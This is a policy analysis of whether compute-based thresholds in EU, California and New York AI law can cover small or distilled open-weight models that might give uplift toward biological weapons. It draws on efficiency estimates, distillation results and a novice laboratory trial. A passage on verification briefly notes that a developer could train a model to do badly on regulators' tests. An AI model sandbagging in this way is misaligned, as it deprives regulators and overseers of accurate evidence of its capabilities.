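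Puri measured the arithmetic and memory traffic needed to generate text, sound and images with models of under 30 billion parameters. Puri then ran repeated simulations, picking the campaign's length, the amount of material, the model's size and other assumptions at random from set ranges. Most of the estimates were within the capacity of one older Nvidia data-centre chip or a high-end Apple desktop. Ten of the Nvidia chips, which would cost some thousands of dollars second-hand, had more capacity than even the upper estimates required.

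These campaigns are all digital and work by producing convincing material cheaply and in quantity. Someone trying to make a biological weapon needs a few correct answers and then has to act on them in a laboratory, so the cost of generating text is hardly the obstacle. Puri's simulation also assumes that the models are good enough for the job. Puri cites experiments in which people found small models' output persuasive or hard to tell from the real thing, but accepts that nobody has fully proved the assumption even for the four campaigns.

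Puri argues that restricting access to compute limits attacks that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance, but does little against an attacker who needs only a small amount of compute to help design a pathogen. Puri adds that defence may also be harder in biology, because producing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than generating a pathogen design. These are reasonable grounds for thinking that a capable small model would be dangerous in biology, but they don't show that one exists.

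### How fast the compute requirement falls

Whether a law covers a model depends on its training compute, so the more relevant evidence is how fast the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance is falling. Estimates range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year.

The figure of three comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predict the next word in two standard collections of text. The compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, or a factor of 5.3 to 1.8 a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, and its data end before developers began to get large gains from training models to reason step by step.

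A higher estimate, about sixfold a year, comes from a wider range of tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Most models had taken only some of the tests, and old tests become too easy for new models, so they fitted one scale for everything:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope sets how quickly the score changes on either side. Because the tests overlap, the fit makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. The researchers used this scale to estimate the gain in efficiency. Their more direct comparisons gave gains of 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, but they consider these estimates unreliable.

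The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. It uses Epoch AI's compute estimates and a general index of capability. For each level on the index, it fits a line to the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The median line shows the compute needed falling 16-fold a year. An average that weights the levels by judgement gives about 60-fold, or a halving every two months. The author's forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

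"Catch-up" progress is the fall in compute needed to reach a level that another developer has already reached. It is close to what matters for the law, because the relevant date is when the first model below the threshold reaches that level, not when the average one does. But measuring progress this way probably overstates the pace. The first developer to reach a level may have used more compute than necessary, which makes the later fall look steeper. Newer models have also had more chance to train on the public tests or similar material. And reasoning models do much of their work while answering, so part of the saving in training compute is offset by the extra compute needed to run them.

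The time a capability takes to fall below a threshold follows from the yearly factor:

years = log(compute needed today ÷ threshold) ÷ log(yearly factor)

The table applies this to a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP of training compute today. The last column shows when a model trained with as little compute as Llama 3 8B would reach it.

| Yearly fall | Source | Below 10^25 (EU) | Down to 7.2×10^23 |
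|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.1 years | 4.5 years |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 1.3 years | 2.8 years |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | just under 10 months | 1.8 years |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | just under 7 months | 1.2 years |

The California and New York thresholds are higher, so a capability drops below them sooner. One that requires 2×10^26 FLOP today would fall below 10^26 in about eight months at the slowest of these rates and two months at the fastest.

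Lowering the thresholds at the same pace would keep the capability covered. After two years, though, the EU threshold would have to be about 1.1×10^24 FLOP at the threefold rate, or 2.8×10^23 at the sixfold rate. The lower figure is not far above the 10^23 at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose, and it would bring a great many harmless models under the heaviest duties.

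All these projections assume a steady rate, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older design to the Transformer, which today's language models use. Most of the rest came from the discovery that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text. Long periods of small refinements separated these jumps. If that pattern continues, the compute needed for a capability might stay above a threshold for years and then suddenly fall below it.

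The same paper reports that efficiency gains were much smaller in small training runs. At around 10^16 FLOP, the total gain may have been only about twentyfold, less than the gain from better hardware. Llama 3 8B used tens of millions of times more compute than that, so the twentyfold figure does not apply to the models in dispute. But if savings generally grow with scale, a method that cuts the compute needed for a 10^26 FLOP run by a factor of ten may help a 10^24 FLOP run much less, and the last column of the table would be too short.

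### How closely open-weight models follow

Falling compute needs matter more because the developers who publish weights are not far behind. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch measures general capability with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, the researchers took the highest-scoring open model and looked for the latest date at which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap was six months when they required the open model to score higher than the best model at the earlier date. A comparable analysis for January 2023 to October 2025 had found a gap of about three months, so open models have not been catching up, but they have kept pace as the best models improved quickly.

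The estimates of training compute in the same data support the critics. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 150.0 on the index and was trained with an estimated 6.6×10^25 FLOP. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2 and was trained with about 5.8×10^24 FLOP. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap almost completely. Within six months of GPT-5's release, people could download a model of roughly the same general ability that was trained with about an eleventh of the compute, which is below the EU threshold.

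Taken literally, that is faster than any rate in the table, but one pair of models is a poor measure of progress. Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, and OpenAI may have used more compute than it needed. By the same estimate, GPT-5 would fall short of the 10^26 threshold in the two state laws.

Kimi K2.5's training compute is fairly typical. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, the larger Qwen3 model from Alibaba and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b between 4×10^24 and 5×10^24 FLOP. All four are open-weight, and the EU would not presume that any of them has systemic risk. Epoch AI gives no compute figure for Kimi K2.6, which scored even higher.

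The true lag is probably longer than four months. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimise harder for the public ones, and that closed companies may hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies here, the lag would be closer to eight months. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in October 2026.

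Even eight months is not much time for a regulator, but it is useful because tests of a closed model can indicate what open models are likely to be able to do by the following year. Such results do not automatically create a duty for the developer of the next open model under any of the three laws.

Models that people can run at home take longer to catch up with the best models. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models which fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind. Some of these models are not far below the compute threshold. Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, took 7.1×10^24 FLOP to train. That is more than the Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, which activates only 22 billion at a time. Developers often use more training compute to make a small model more capable, which brings at least some of the better small models closer to being covered by the law.

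### What distillation transfers

Distillation can improve a small model without that expense. How much of the teacher's ability the student gains depends on the subject. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, with four students that began as versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and were trained further on R1's outputs. It compares them on MATH, a set of competition math problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

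| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student kept nearly all of the teacher's skill in mathematics. On GPQA, it kept about half of the teacher's advantage over guessing, and the smallest student kept about a fifth. Guessing earns 25% on GPQA because each question has four possible answers. A likely reason for the difference is that a student can learn a method from worked examples and apply it to new problems, but cannot work out a scientific fact that it never learned.

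The distillation took very little compute. Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 in this way. One pass through those tokens takes about 1.7×10^20 FLOP for the 7-billion-parameter student, less than a single A100 chip could perform in a week at full speed. The student's original training had used about 8.2×10^23 FLOP and R1's around 4×10^24, so both models were below the EU threshold before the distillation began.

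The savings from distillation look smaller across a broad range of abilities. Epoch AI's essay estimates them at several-fold but calls the evidence patchy. Olmo 3, a fully open family of models, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. The essay's author doubts that distillation generally saves a factor of ten, the upper figure that Pistillo and Villalobos suggest, and would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. A developer who cares about one narrow skill could save much more.

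Distillation also takes some expertise. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a post in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, describes many cases in which training on a teacher model's outputs unexpectedly made the student model worse. Copying text from a better model is easy, but choosing and mixing it so that the student improves is a research problem. This should slow down amateurs more than established companies, which produce most of the capable open models.

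Factual knowledge is the main thing small models lack. A model stores facts in its parameters, so one with a few billion parameters can hold fewer than one with a trillion. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of recall. Many tasks in biology do, since a useful answer may depend on the properties of a particular organism or reagent.

A search tool can supply some of the knowledge a small model lacks by letting it look up facts on the internet or in a folder of scientific papers. The model still has to search for the right thing, detect when two sources conflict and identify when a method for one organism will not work for another. These tasks require background knowledge, so search probably helps much more with simple factual questions than with practical laboratory problems.

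A model can also make up for some missing training by using more compute when it answers, for example by trying a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that spending 100 to 1,000 times more compute on answers can usually replace about a hundredfold of training compute, within limits. That is expensive for a company with millions of customers, but one determined person could afford it. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 1.6×10^13 FLOP to write a thousand-token answer, so a thousand attempts would take an A100 less than a minute at full speed. The compute thresholds do not count the compute used for answering. But the technique works only if the best attempt can be identified. A computer can do this for mathematics and code, while in biology it often takes an experiment.

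### Whether the gains carry over to biology

Most of the evidence so far comes from general benchmarks, and a critic can fairly object that these may be a poor guide to biological capability. Ho and colleagues (2025) admit that a single number cannot really capture what a model can do. In their results, Anthropic's Claude models did better at coding than the common scale predicted and worse on a test with images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. If a similar mismatch exists in biology, a rate of progress averaged over 38 tests would be misleading.

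In the distillation results, student models retained mathematics far better than graduate-level science, and only part of GPQA covers biology. If ability in biology depends heavily on recall, the compute it needs has probably been falling more slowly than the compute for general tests, and the estimates of 16 or 60 times a year would be too high for biology.

The critics reply, with good reason, that developers can focus training on particular skills. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved performance on particular tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the compute used for pre-training. Further training a small open model on biology texts might therefore make it better at biology than its general scores suggest. Cybersecurity offers a partial precedent for a dangerous skill reaching open models. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn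 published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 each. But a model can test a browser attack, get a clear result within minutes and try again, while feedback in biology is rarely that quick.

A slower fall in the compute needed would make the argument less urgent but would not defeat it. If the compute needed in biology took twice as long to halve as it does on general tests, every time in the table of thresholds would double. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP would then fall below the EU threshold in 4.2 years at the slowest rate and 2.6 years at the sixfold rate. Legislators with 4.2 years could reasonably wait for better evidence, but a law with a fixed threshold would still eventually fail to cover the capability.

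The decline could also stop if some abilities in biology rest on more facts than a small model can hold. That would be reassuring about models that run on a laptop, but much less so about sub-threshold models in general, which include some of the largest in existence. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters in which to store knowledge, yet its training took only roughly 10^25 FLOP. A model large enough to hold worrying knowledge of biology could therefore still fall below a compute threshold.

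## The view that a compute threshold should remain the trigger

People who want to keep compute thresholds mostly accept that a dangerous model could fall below one. Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude" proxy for risk, because compute, prediction error, ability and harm are only loosely linked. They think the threshold should be only a first filter, and that tests and risk assessments should then determine what the developer has to do.

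### Why compute comes first

The first filter for regulating models has to be usable before anyone knows what they can do, and a compute threshold meets that requirement. Companies budget for large training runs in advance, so the European Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before pre-training starts and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the run will pass 10^25 FLOP. A developer who knows early that a model will pass the threshold can also take precautions during training, such as protecting the weights against theft. A test of biological capability cannot give this early notice because it can only be run once the model exists.

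Compute is also easier to check than test results. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a US law journal, points out that cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, so their records could confirm a developer's figure. Test scores can shift with small changes in the wording of a question, evaluators choose different tests, and a company could train its model to do badly on a test it knows regulators use. The article describes biological weapons as particularly difficult to test for, since evaluators need specialist knowledge and some of the relevant information is sensitive for national security. Cloud records would help less with a Chinese developer, though, because a regulator in Brussels or Sacramento may be unable to obtain them.

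The cost of compute keeps small developers below the thresholds. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that a final training run would cost about 7 million dollars at 10^25 FLOP and 70 million at 10^26, on an optimistic assumption about chip rental. They also cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years, so the same runs would cost roughly half as much now. Nearly everyone outside the big AI companies still falls below the California and New York thresholds. Universities also fall below the EU threshold, but a well-funded start-up could cross it.

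Heim and Koessler add that a compute threshold is hard to evade. With the same methods, a developer that uses less compute gets a less capable model, whereas it can often change a benchmark score without changing much else. They regard gains in algorithmic efficiency as natural progress that happens with or without a law. Distillation fits this argument badly, because a developer can choose it for a particular model, and the hidden-teacher scheme that Pistillo and Villalobos describe is a deliberate way to stay below the threshold.

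Other laws use similar filters. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, and the US Environmental Protection Agency starts its ecological risk assessments by checking whether the concentration of a contaminant has passed a set level. Compute, however, is several steps away from any harm, whereas a contaminant does the damage itself. Heim and Koessler respond that the cruder the measure, the cheaper and more reversible the duties should be. This works well for models that the filter catches by mistake, since in the EU their providers can contest the classification. But a model that the filter wrongly leaves out is reviewed only if a regulator looks for it.

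The Commission reasoned similarly when it defined a general-purpose model. It decided it could not draw up a precise list of capabilities, because these models have so many abilities and uses. Compute combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data in one figure that developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission called it an imperfect proxy but the most suitable approach for now, and promised to keep looking for other criteria that small companies could apply relatively easily. It may consider benchmarks in future.

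These reasons concern whether a model is general, and they apply only partly to whether it is dangerous. A list of everything a general-purpose model can do would be endless, but a regulator worried about biological weapons needs tests in only one field. The AI Act itself sets the 10^25 presumption, and it also says that the Commission should evaluate high-impact capabilities with "indicators and benchmarks". The Commission's case against a list of capabilities is therefore weaker when applied to biology tests.

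### Why California dropped smaller models

Late in SB 53's passage, California legislators narrowed the bill to exclude foundation models that do not meet the compute threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists this among the changes made since the committee last approved the bill. Other changes raised the revenue line for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, removed the independent audits due to start in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covers.

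The committee gives one reason for the whole list, "to address opposition concerns". It does not claim that smaller models are safe, and it accepts that a model capable of catastrophic harm may need less compute as training becomes more efficient. Its remedy is the yearly review by the state's Department of Technology, which it thinks could recommend criteria based on what models can do. That may be optimistic, since the statute directs the department to keep the definition focused on frontier models.

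The exclusion is odd given the veto that led to SB 53. Its predecessor, SB 1047, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 partly because it left out smaller models. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous," he wrote, and he worried that the bill would give the public a false sense of security. The expert group he then convened advised against relying on any single threshold. It also wanted lawmakers to be able to update the number and to replace the metric itself.

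The change probably affected big companies more than small ones. Parts of the committee's analysis still seem to describe an earlier version of the bill, in which a "large developer" had duties covering its foundation models in general. If so, the amendment mainly exempted large companies' smaller models, such as an open model distilled from a company's flagship. The bill probably never covered start-ups and foreign laboratories that make only small models.

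### Early warning from frontier models

Leaving out small models matters less if large ones reach a dangerous ability first. New abilities usually appear in the models trained with the most compute, which are above the threshold. Developers have to test these models, and the results indicate what models trained with less compute will be able to do later. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, governments and companies can study the ability, develop safety practices and build defences before it spreads.

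Open models trail the best closed ones by only four to eight months on general tests, and public institutions rarely act that quickly. The Commission was working on a possible change to the 10^25 figure in July 2025, and nine months later it had not committed to one. The lag in biology may be longer, but nobody has measured it well enough to plan around it.

A regulator gains some time if it learns of a worrying ability before the model's release, and a California rule could make this possible. The state requires large frontier developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, normally every three months. But because the summaries cover risks from internal use, they might leave out how useful a model would be to an outsider who wants to make a weapon.

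The warning also depends on the leading model being above the threshold. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5 is below the threshold used in California and New York. If so, neither state's law would have required OpenAI to report a new biological ability in it, even if both laws had been in force. OpenAI publishes safety results for its main models anyway, but that warning comes from company policy rather than the threshold.

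Some dangerous abilities may appear in small models first. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery model. When researchers reversed its goal to search for toxic molecules, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. MegaSyn was a specialised design tool, and such tools often need very little compute. The expectation that dangerous abilities will appear in large models first is much more plausible for chatbots, which rely on broad knowledge and reasoning.

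Even a timely warning places no legal duty on small developers. Suppose tests in March show that a closed frontier model can guide a novice through a difficult laboratory procedure. In September, a company could publish the weights of a model trained with 6×10^24 FLOP, and none of the three laws would require it to test for that ability or to withhold the model if it found it. The warning is more useful for defences that do not depend on the developer. For example, companies that make DNA to order could screen their orders more strictly, as researchers proposed after a classroom exercise with chatbots at MIT, which the California committee describes. The timing argument would be a good one if governments used the months after the warning to strengthen such defences, but the threshold itself only marks the start of that period.

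### Counting the teacher's compute

Supporters of compute thresholds are open to several changes in which compute is counted or where the threshold is set. One is to add the compute of a distilled model's teacher to the student's total. The Commission's guidelines don't count the teacher's compute, and New York repealed its clause on distilled models before it took effect.

An outside developer often cannot know how much compute was used to train a closed teacher model, because companies seldom publish the figure. But the developer may not need an exact figure, because if the teacher alone is above the threshold, so is the student, and outside estimates can often show whether the teacher is above it. The estimate for GPT-5 would have to be more than six times too high for the model to fall below the EU threshold. For teachers close to the threshold, a law could borrow the Commission's rule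 for modified models, which gives a fixed substitute figure to companies that cannot find out the original model's compute.

Public synthetic data is a harder problem. The Commission already exempts it because developers may not recognise it, and they would find it even harder to identify the teacher model that generated it. The web now contains so much chatbot text that, under a strict rule, the developer of almost any model trained on recent web pages would have to count the compute of several frontier models. An exemption for public data would prevent this but leave a loophole, because one company could publish a teacher's answers and another could train on them.

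Counting all of the teacher's compute also gives odd results for weak students. The smallest of the DeepSeek-R1 students kept little of its teacher's ability in science. If its teacher had been trained with 5×10^25 FLOP, the rule would have put the two in the same legal class. A lawmaker could instead count the teacher's compute in proportion to its share of the training text. For the 8-billion-parameter student in the earlier example, which took one trillion of its 15 trillion tokens from such a teacher, the sum would be:

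5×10^25 ÷ 15 + 8.2×10^23 ≈ 4.2×10^24 FLOP

This is less than half the EU threshold, so the proportional rule would release the student that the full rule catches.

Even the full rule would cover only students of large teachers. The 7-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1 would total about 4.8×10^24 FLOP, including its teacher's compute, which is still below the EU threshold. The rule would also not cover developers who improve a small model with better data and no teacher.

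### A lower threshold for biological data

US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set two compute thresholds. Companies had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and about any model trained with more than 10^23 "using primarily biological sequence data". They also had to report how they protected the weights and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, but a future law could set similar thresholds.

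The clause was aimed at models that learn from biological sequence data, which is strings of letters that stand for DNA, RNA or proteins. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of only one such model that had probably passed 10^23. They doubt that the threshold suits this field. Tools for a single biological task, such as predicting the shape of a protein, need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models and depend more on the quality of their data. A threshold low enough to catch them would cover many laboratories.

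The clause would also have missed the small open language models in this dispute. Llama 3 8B is above 10^23 FLOP, but Meta trained it mostly on ordinary text. Suppose that a new law counted biology papers as well, and that a company trained Llama 3 8B further on 10 billion tokens of them:

6 × (8×10^9) × 10^10 = 4.8×10^20 FLOP

That is about 200 times below the biology threshold, and the papers would make up less than 0.1% of all the text the model had seen, so the model would meet neither of the clause's conditions. If the law required a much smaller share of biological data, it would start to cover every general model, because ordinary web text includes a fair amount of biology. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* raises this problem of mixed data and adds that a regulator may find it technically difficult to verify how much biological data a developer used.

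### A lower general threshold

Lowering the general threshold would cover more of the capable open models. At 10^24 FLOP, the EU's heaviest duties would apply to Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B, which include some of the most capable. Llama 3 8B and the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 would still fall slightly below the threshold.

A threshold of 10^23 would also catch those two, along with more than 200 other models. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a training run of that size costs about 70,000 dollars, so the threshold would no longer spare small developers. The Commission faced this problem when it chose 10^23 as its indicator of a general-purpose model. Its draft had used several reference models trained with less compute, but the Commission dropped them as unrepresentative because academic groups and non-profits had made them purely for research.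 Limits on the hardware that runs small models would be even less targeted, since Puri's estimates suggest they would affect ordinary users.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that a lower threshold is unwarranted for general-purpose models because smaller ones have not yet posed extreme risks. It gives more support to a lower threshold for open models, at least for some requirements, because others can train these models further and nobody can withdraw them. Heim and Koessler's principle that crude measures should trigger only light duties also supports this. A law could require anyone who publishes the weights of a model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP to run a biology evaluation and report it first, and reserve heavier duties for models above 10^25. The EU, by contrast, currently exempts most open-source developers from documenting their tests.

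### Coverage by company

A law could also cover companies instead of individual models. Once a company had trained one model above the threshold, it would have duties for all its models. SB 53 seems to have worked roughly this way before the September amendments. This approach would avoid most of the arguments about how to count compute, and would settle the unclear EU case of a company that distils its own large model.

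The approach misses companies that make only models below the threshold. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to SB 53's revenue threshold on similar grounds, arguing that small firms can build risky models and citing DeepSeek. The governor's expert group had also called thresholds based on a company's general properties undesirable, because it thought they would miss important small developers and cover huge companies from other industries that were only trying out AI. Anthropic, which supported the bill, considered the exemptions reasonable because smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models. That may be true on average, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 roughly matched GPT-5.

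The worry about covering companies from other industries applies to tests based on revenue, but a rule that starts from a company's largest training run would not cover a bank or a retailer. The worry about small developers applies to both kinds of rule.

The table shows how three of the repairs would apply to six models, using the EU threshold of 10^25 for the teacher rule and the company rule. It leaves out the biology clause because that clause would cover none of the six.

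| Model | Teacher's compute counted in full | General threshold of 10^24 | Coverage by company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | Only if it learned from a large teacher | Yes | Only if Moonshot has trained a model above 10^25 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Only if it learned from a large teacher | Yes | Yes, if the GPT-5 estimate is right |
| 7-billion-parameter R1 student (DeepSeek) | No | No | Depends on V4-Pro, which is too close to call |
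| 8-billion-parameter student of another firm's 5×10^25 teacher | Yes | No | Only if its developer has trained a model above 10^25 |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | No | No | Yes, because of Llama 3.1 405B |
| Biology fine-tune of Llama 3 8B by a small company | No | No | No |

### The EU's review of the 10^25 figure

Most of the political pressure on the EU's threshold is to raise it. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and giving companies a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission can change the figure on its own through a delegated act, and it planned to brief the member states that September.

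An internal Commission note from early 2026 listed the review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but gave less priority to the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). If these are the criteria for designating individual models, the Commission is reconsidering the threshold while putting off work on the part of the Act that could cover models below it. In April the Commission still had not committed to an update, although Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the coming months.

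The wording of the Act supports raising the threshold. Under Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, updated thresholds should "reflect the state of the art". Heim and Koessler read the Act as aimed at a moving group of models at and above the frontier, which would mean raising the threshold as the leading models use more compute. They put that growth at about fourfold a year. After two years, a threshold that followed the frontier would have risen from 10^25 to 1.6×10^26 FLOP, while one that followed a fixed level of capability would have fallen to about 1.1×10^24, even at the threefold yearly rate of efficiency gains. The two thresholds would differ by a factor of more than 140, so no single number could serve both purposes. A comment published by the law firm Pinsent Masons describes the same conflict, with many models now above the threshold while DeepSeek has reached frontier capabilities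 with less compute. It recommends adding capability benchmarks.

Erben and colleagues' proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would leave more open models outside the systemic-risk duties. Meta would no longer have those duties for Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, now a borderline case, would clearly fall outside them. A company that trained a teacher with 5×10^25 FLOP and distilled a small model from it would no longer have the duties for either, so the EU would have no automatic way to reach the small model. The Commission would also stop receiving automatic notice of models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, which include GPT-5 on Epoch AI's estimate. Test results from those models would otherwise have given the earliest warning of what open models could soon do.

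## The view that small open models add too little biological risk to regulate

People who propose moving the compute threshold, or counting more compute towards it, assume that some models below it are dangerous enough to regulate. Sceptics doubt this for biology. They judge a model by the risk it adds to what people could already do with existing resources, including every model whose weights are public. They argue that if thousands of people already have an equally capable model, releasing another changes almost nothing, and a law that delays the release burdens the developer without making anyone safer.

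Early sceptics thought a chatbot could not tell people anything they couldn't find with a search engine, according to *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, replies in the article that getting a complete answer to a typed question is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing. Uplift studies can test who is right by comparing people who have a model with people who have only the internet.

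Comparing each new model only with those already released can miss a large cumulative increase in risk. If ten successive open models each raised a novice's chance of success by 10% over the one before, together they would multiply that chance by about 2.6. A regulator who always used the latest model as the baseline would see only a 10% increase each time and would never find a reason to act. California's SB 53 partly avoids this problem because its exemption for public information does not cover information available only from other foundation models.

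### Information as one step among many

Abi Olvera, of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience for a series of essays. She notes in *Tacit Knowledge* that written instructions have long been public and that the hard part is carrying them out. Biologists learn by failing repeatedly under someone experienced. Even pipetting, the basic skill of moving small amounts of liquid, can take a student more than 50 attempts to get right.

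A weapon also requires materials, equipment, testing and a means of delivery. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera illustrates the difficulty using the example of a plan with seven steps that each have a 50% chance of working. The chance that all seven work is 0.5^7, or about 0.8%. If a model made one step certain to work, the chance would only double, to about 1.6%.

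The calculation assumes one attempt at each step. Someone who could try each step three times would have an 87.5% chance of completing each and about a 39% chance of completing them all. However, a novice's real chance at many steps is probably far below 50%, and some failures would use up scarce materials or attract attention. The example shows why help with planning alone achieves little, but the result depends heavily on the numbers chosen.

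Few people seem to want such weapons. Olvera's interviewees in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* point out that an attacker cannot aim a virus or control its timing, and that bombs and guns are cheaper and more predictable. Transformer adds that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedical science every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. This is good evidence that trained biologists rarely want to kill, though it is weaker evidence about people who want to kill but lack the training, the group that worries Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

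Jia, Bostock and Mak also dispute how much protection inexperience gives. Their October 2026 SecureBio article, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

### What restrictions would cost

On 24 July 2026 a group of companies published an open letter to US policymakers, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). AI News (2026) counted about two dozen signatories that day, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and a later version lists around 270. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. The immediate dispute was over a possible US ban on Chinese models, according to Fortune (2026).

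The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and universities use advanced AI without training their own models or paying for the most expensive ones. Customers can keep their data on their own machines and switch suppliers. Outside researchers can examine the models and fix their faults, whereas a few closed models would concentrate failures in a few places. The signatories also defend distillation as a normal development technique and want narrow legal action against unlawful copying of closed models.

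The signatories accept that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability. They apply this argument to cybersecurity and never mention biology, where equal access to a model would help defenders less because vaccines take a long time to produce. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or software for running open models, which gives them a commercial interest in the outcome.

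In biology, a stronger argument is that open models help ordinary research. Anthropic restricts its recent models on a wide range of biological questions that could serve either medicine or weapons, so a scientist working on a vaccine may get a refusal. An open model that runs on the laboratory's own computers can answer, and the laboratory can keep confidential data on site. Strict rules on open models would take this option away from many legitimate users, though a duty to test a model before release would burden them much less than a ban.

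Anthropic did not sign. In its reply, which Willison (2026) quotes, the company warned of biological attacks and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, but said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

### A trial in a real laboratory

The sceptics' best evidence comes from a randomised trial by Active Site, a US non-profit, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless type used in gene therapy.

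About half the participants could use only the internet. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. The only instruction participants received was safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI models. They had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

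The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

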